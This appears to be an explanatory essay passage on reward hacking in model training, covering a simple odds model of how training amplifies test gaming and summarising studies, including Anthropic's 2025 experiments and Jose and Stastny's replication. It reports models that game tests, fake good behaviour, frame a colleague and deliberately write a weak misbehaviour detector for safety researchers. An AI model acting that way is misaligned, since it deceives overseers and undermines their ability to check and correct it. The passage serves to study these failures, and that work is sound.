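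The Qwen team's last premise is that training inevitably widens the gap between the check and the goal. The team cites Skalse and colleagues, but their theorem shows only that a harmful way to raise the score nearly always exists, not that training will find it. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, the true reward rose and then fell in only a minority of cases. The Qwen team does have a clear example from its own training. Without the monitor, passes with no detected shortcut fell sharply late in the run, while the overall pass rate could stay high. This shows that the problem occurs with that model and those tests, but not that it would occur with every fixed check.

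The word "effective" also covers two different problems. The team counts a check as worn out when the agent exploits it, but also when scores no longer separate good work from better work, because training then has little to learn from. Even a perfect check would reach that point once the agent solved every task. The remedy would be harder tasks, and the old check could stay as it was. (A fixed test set also becomes less reliable through reuse, even if the agent never games it.)

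For open-ended work, developers should still plan to repair their checks, because a capable agent will probably find some of the gaps in them. However, the evidence doesn't show that this will happen on every task.

### When training rewards the gaming

A repair also comes too late for whatever the agent has already learned. In a training loop, a gamed pass earns the same reward as an honest one, so training makes the gaming more common. As a simple model, suppose that each round of training multiplies the odds of gaming by

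e^(g − h)

where g is the pass rate of gamed attempts and h that of honest ones. If gaming always passes and honest work passes half the time, gaming grows from 1% of attempts to 60% after 10 rounds and 99.6% after 20. It grows faster still on impossible tasks, where h is zero, and doesn't grow at all if honest work always passes.

If the developers then repair the check so that gamed attempts always fail, the odds in this example fall as fast as they rose, so a later repair means a longer recovery. A real model may also have learned something besides the shortcut, and repairing the check may not remove it.

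Anthropic tested this in experiments published in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be well behaved, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming.

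Training prompts that strictly warned against gaming led to much more of this wider misbehaviour, while prompts that allowed gaming greatly reduced it. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to game doesn't learn to connect gaming with deception and sabotage. The effect of the warnings fits this, since a model that games despite a ban is rewarded for disobedience. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses such permission in training Claude, as a backstop for gaming that it fails to detect.

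Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the main result with another model, Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, and hinted at ways to cheat. As the model learned to game the tests, it also misbehaved more in other situations, such as by framing a colleague for a crime. Misbehaviour stayed at about the same low level in runs where the model never learned to game the tests and in runs where the prompt permitted it to. However, *Shallow Beliefs* cites another replication that found no measurable benefit from permission, so the remedy may depend on the model or set-up.

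Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. Before the programming training, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented gaming as a helpful way to find faults in tests. The model then spoke approvingly of gaming, even when challenged. But once it had learned to game, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Developers therefore can't rely on what a model says about gaming to predict how further training will change it.

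Permitting a model to game a bad check limits the damage but doesn't fix the check. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models trained on arithmetic puzzles gamed the check in nearly every attempt when the training prompt pointed to the loophole, but almost never in later tests without that prompt. However, a model that games nearly every training task gets little practice at solving them, so its developers still have a reason to find and close the loophole.
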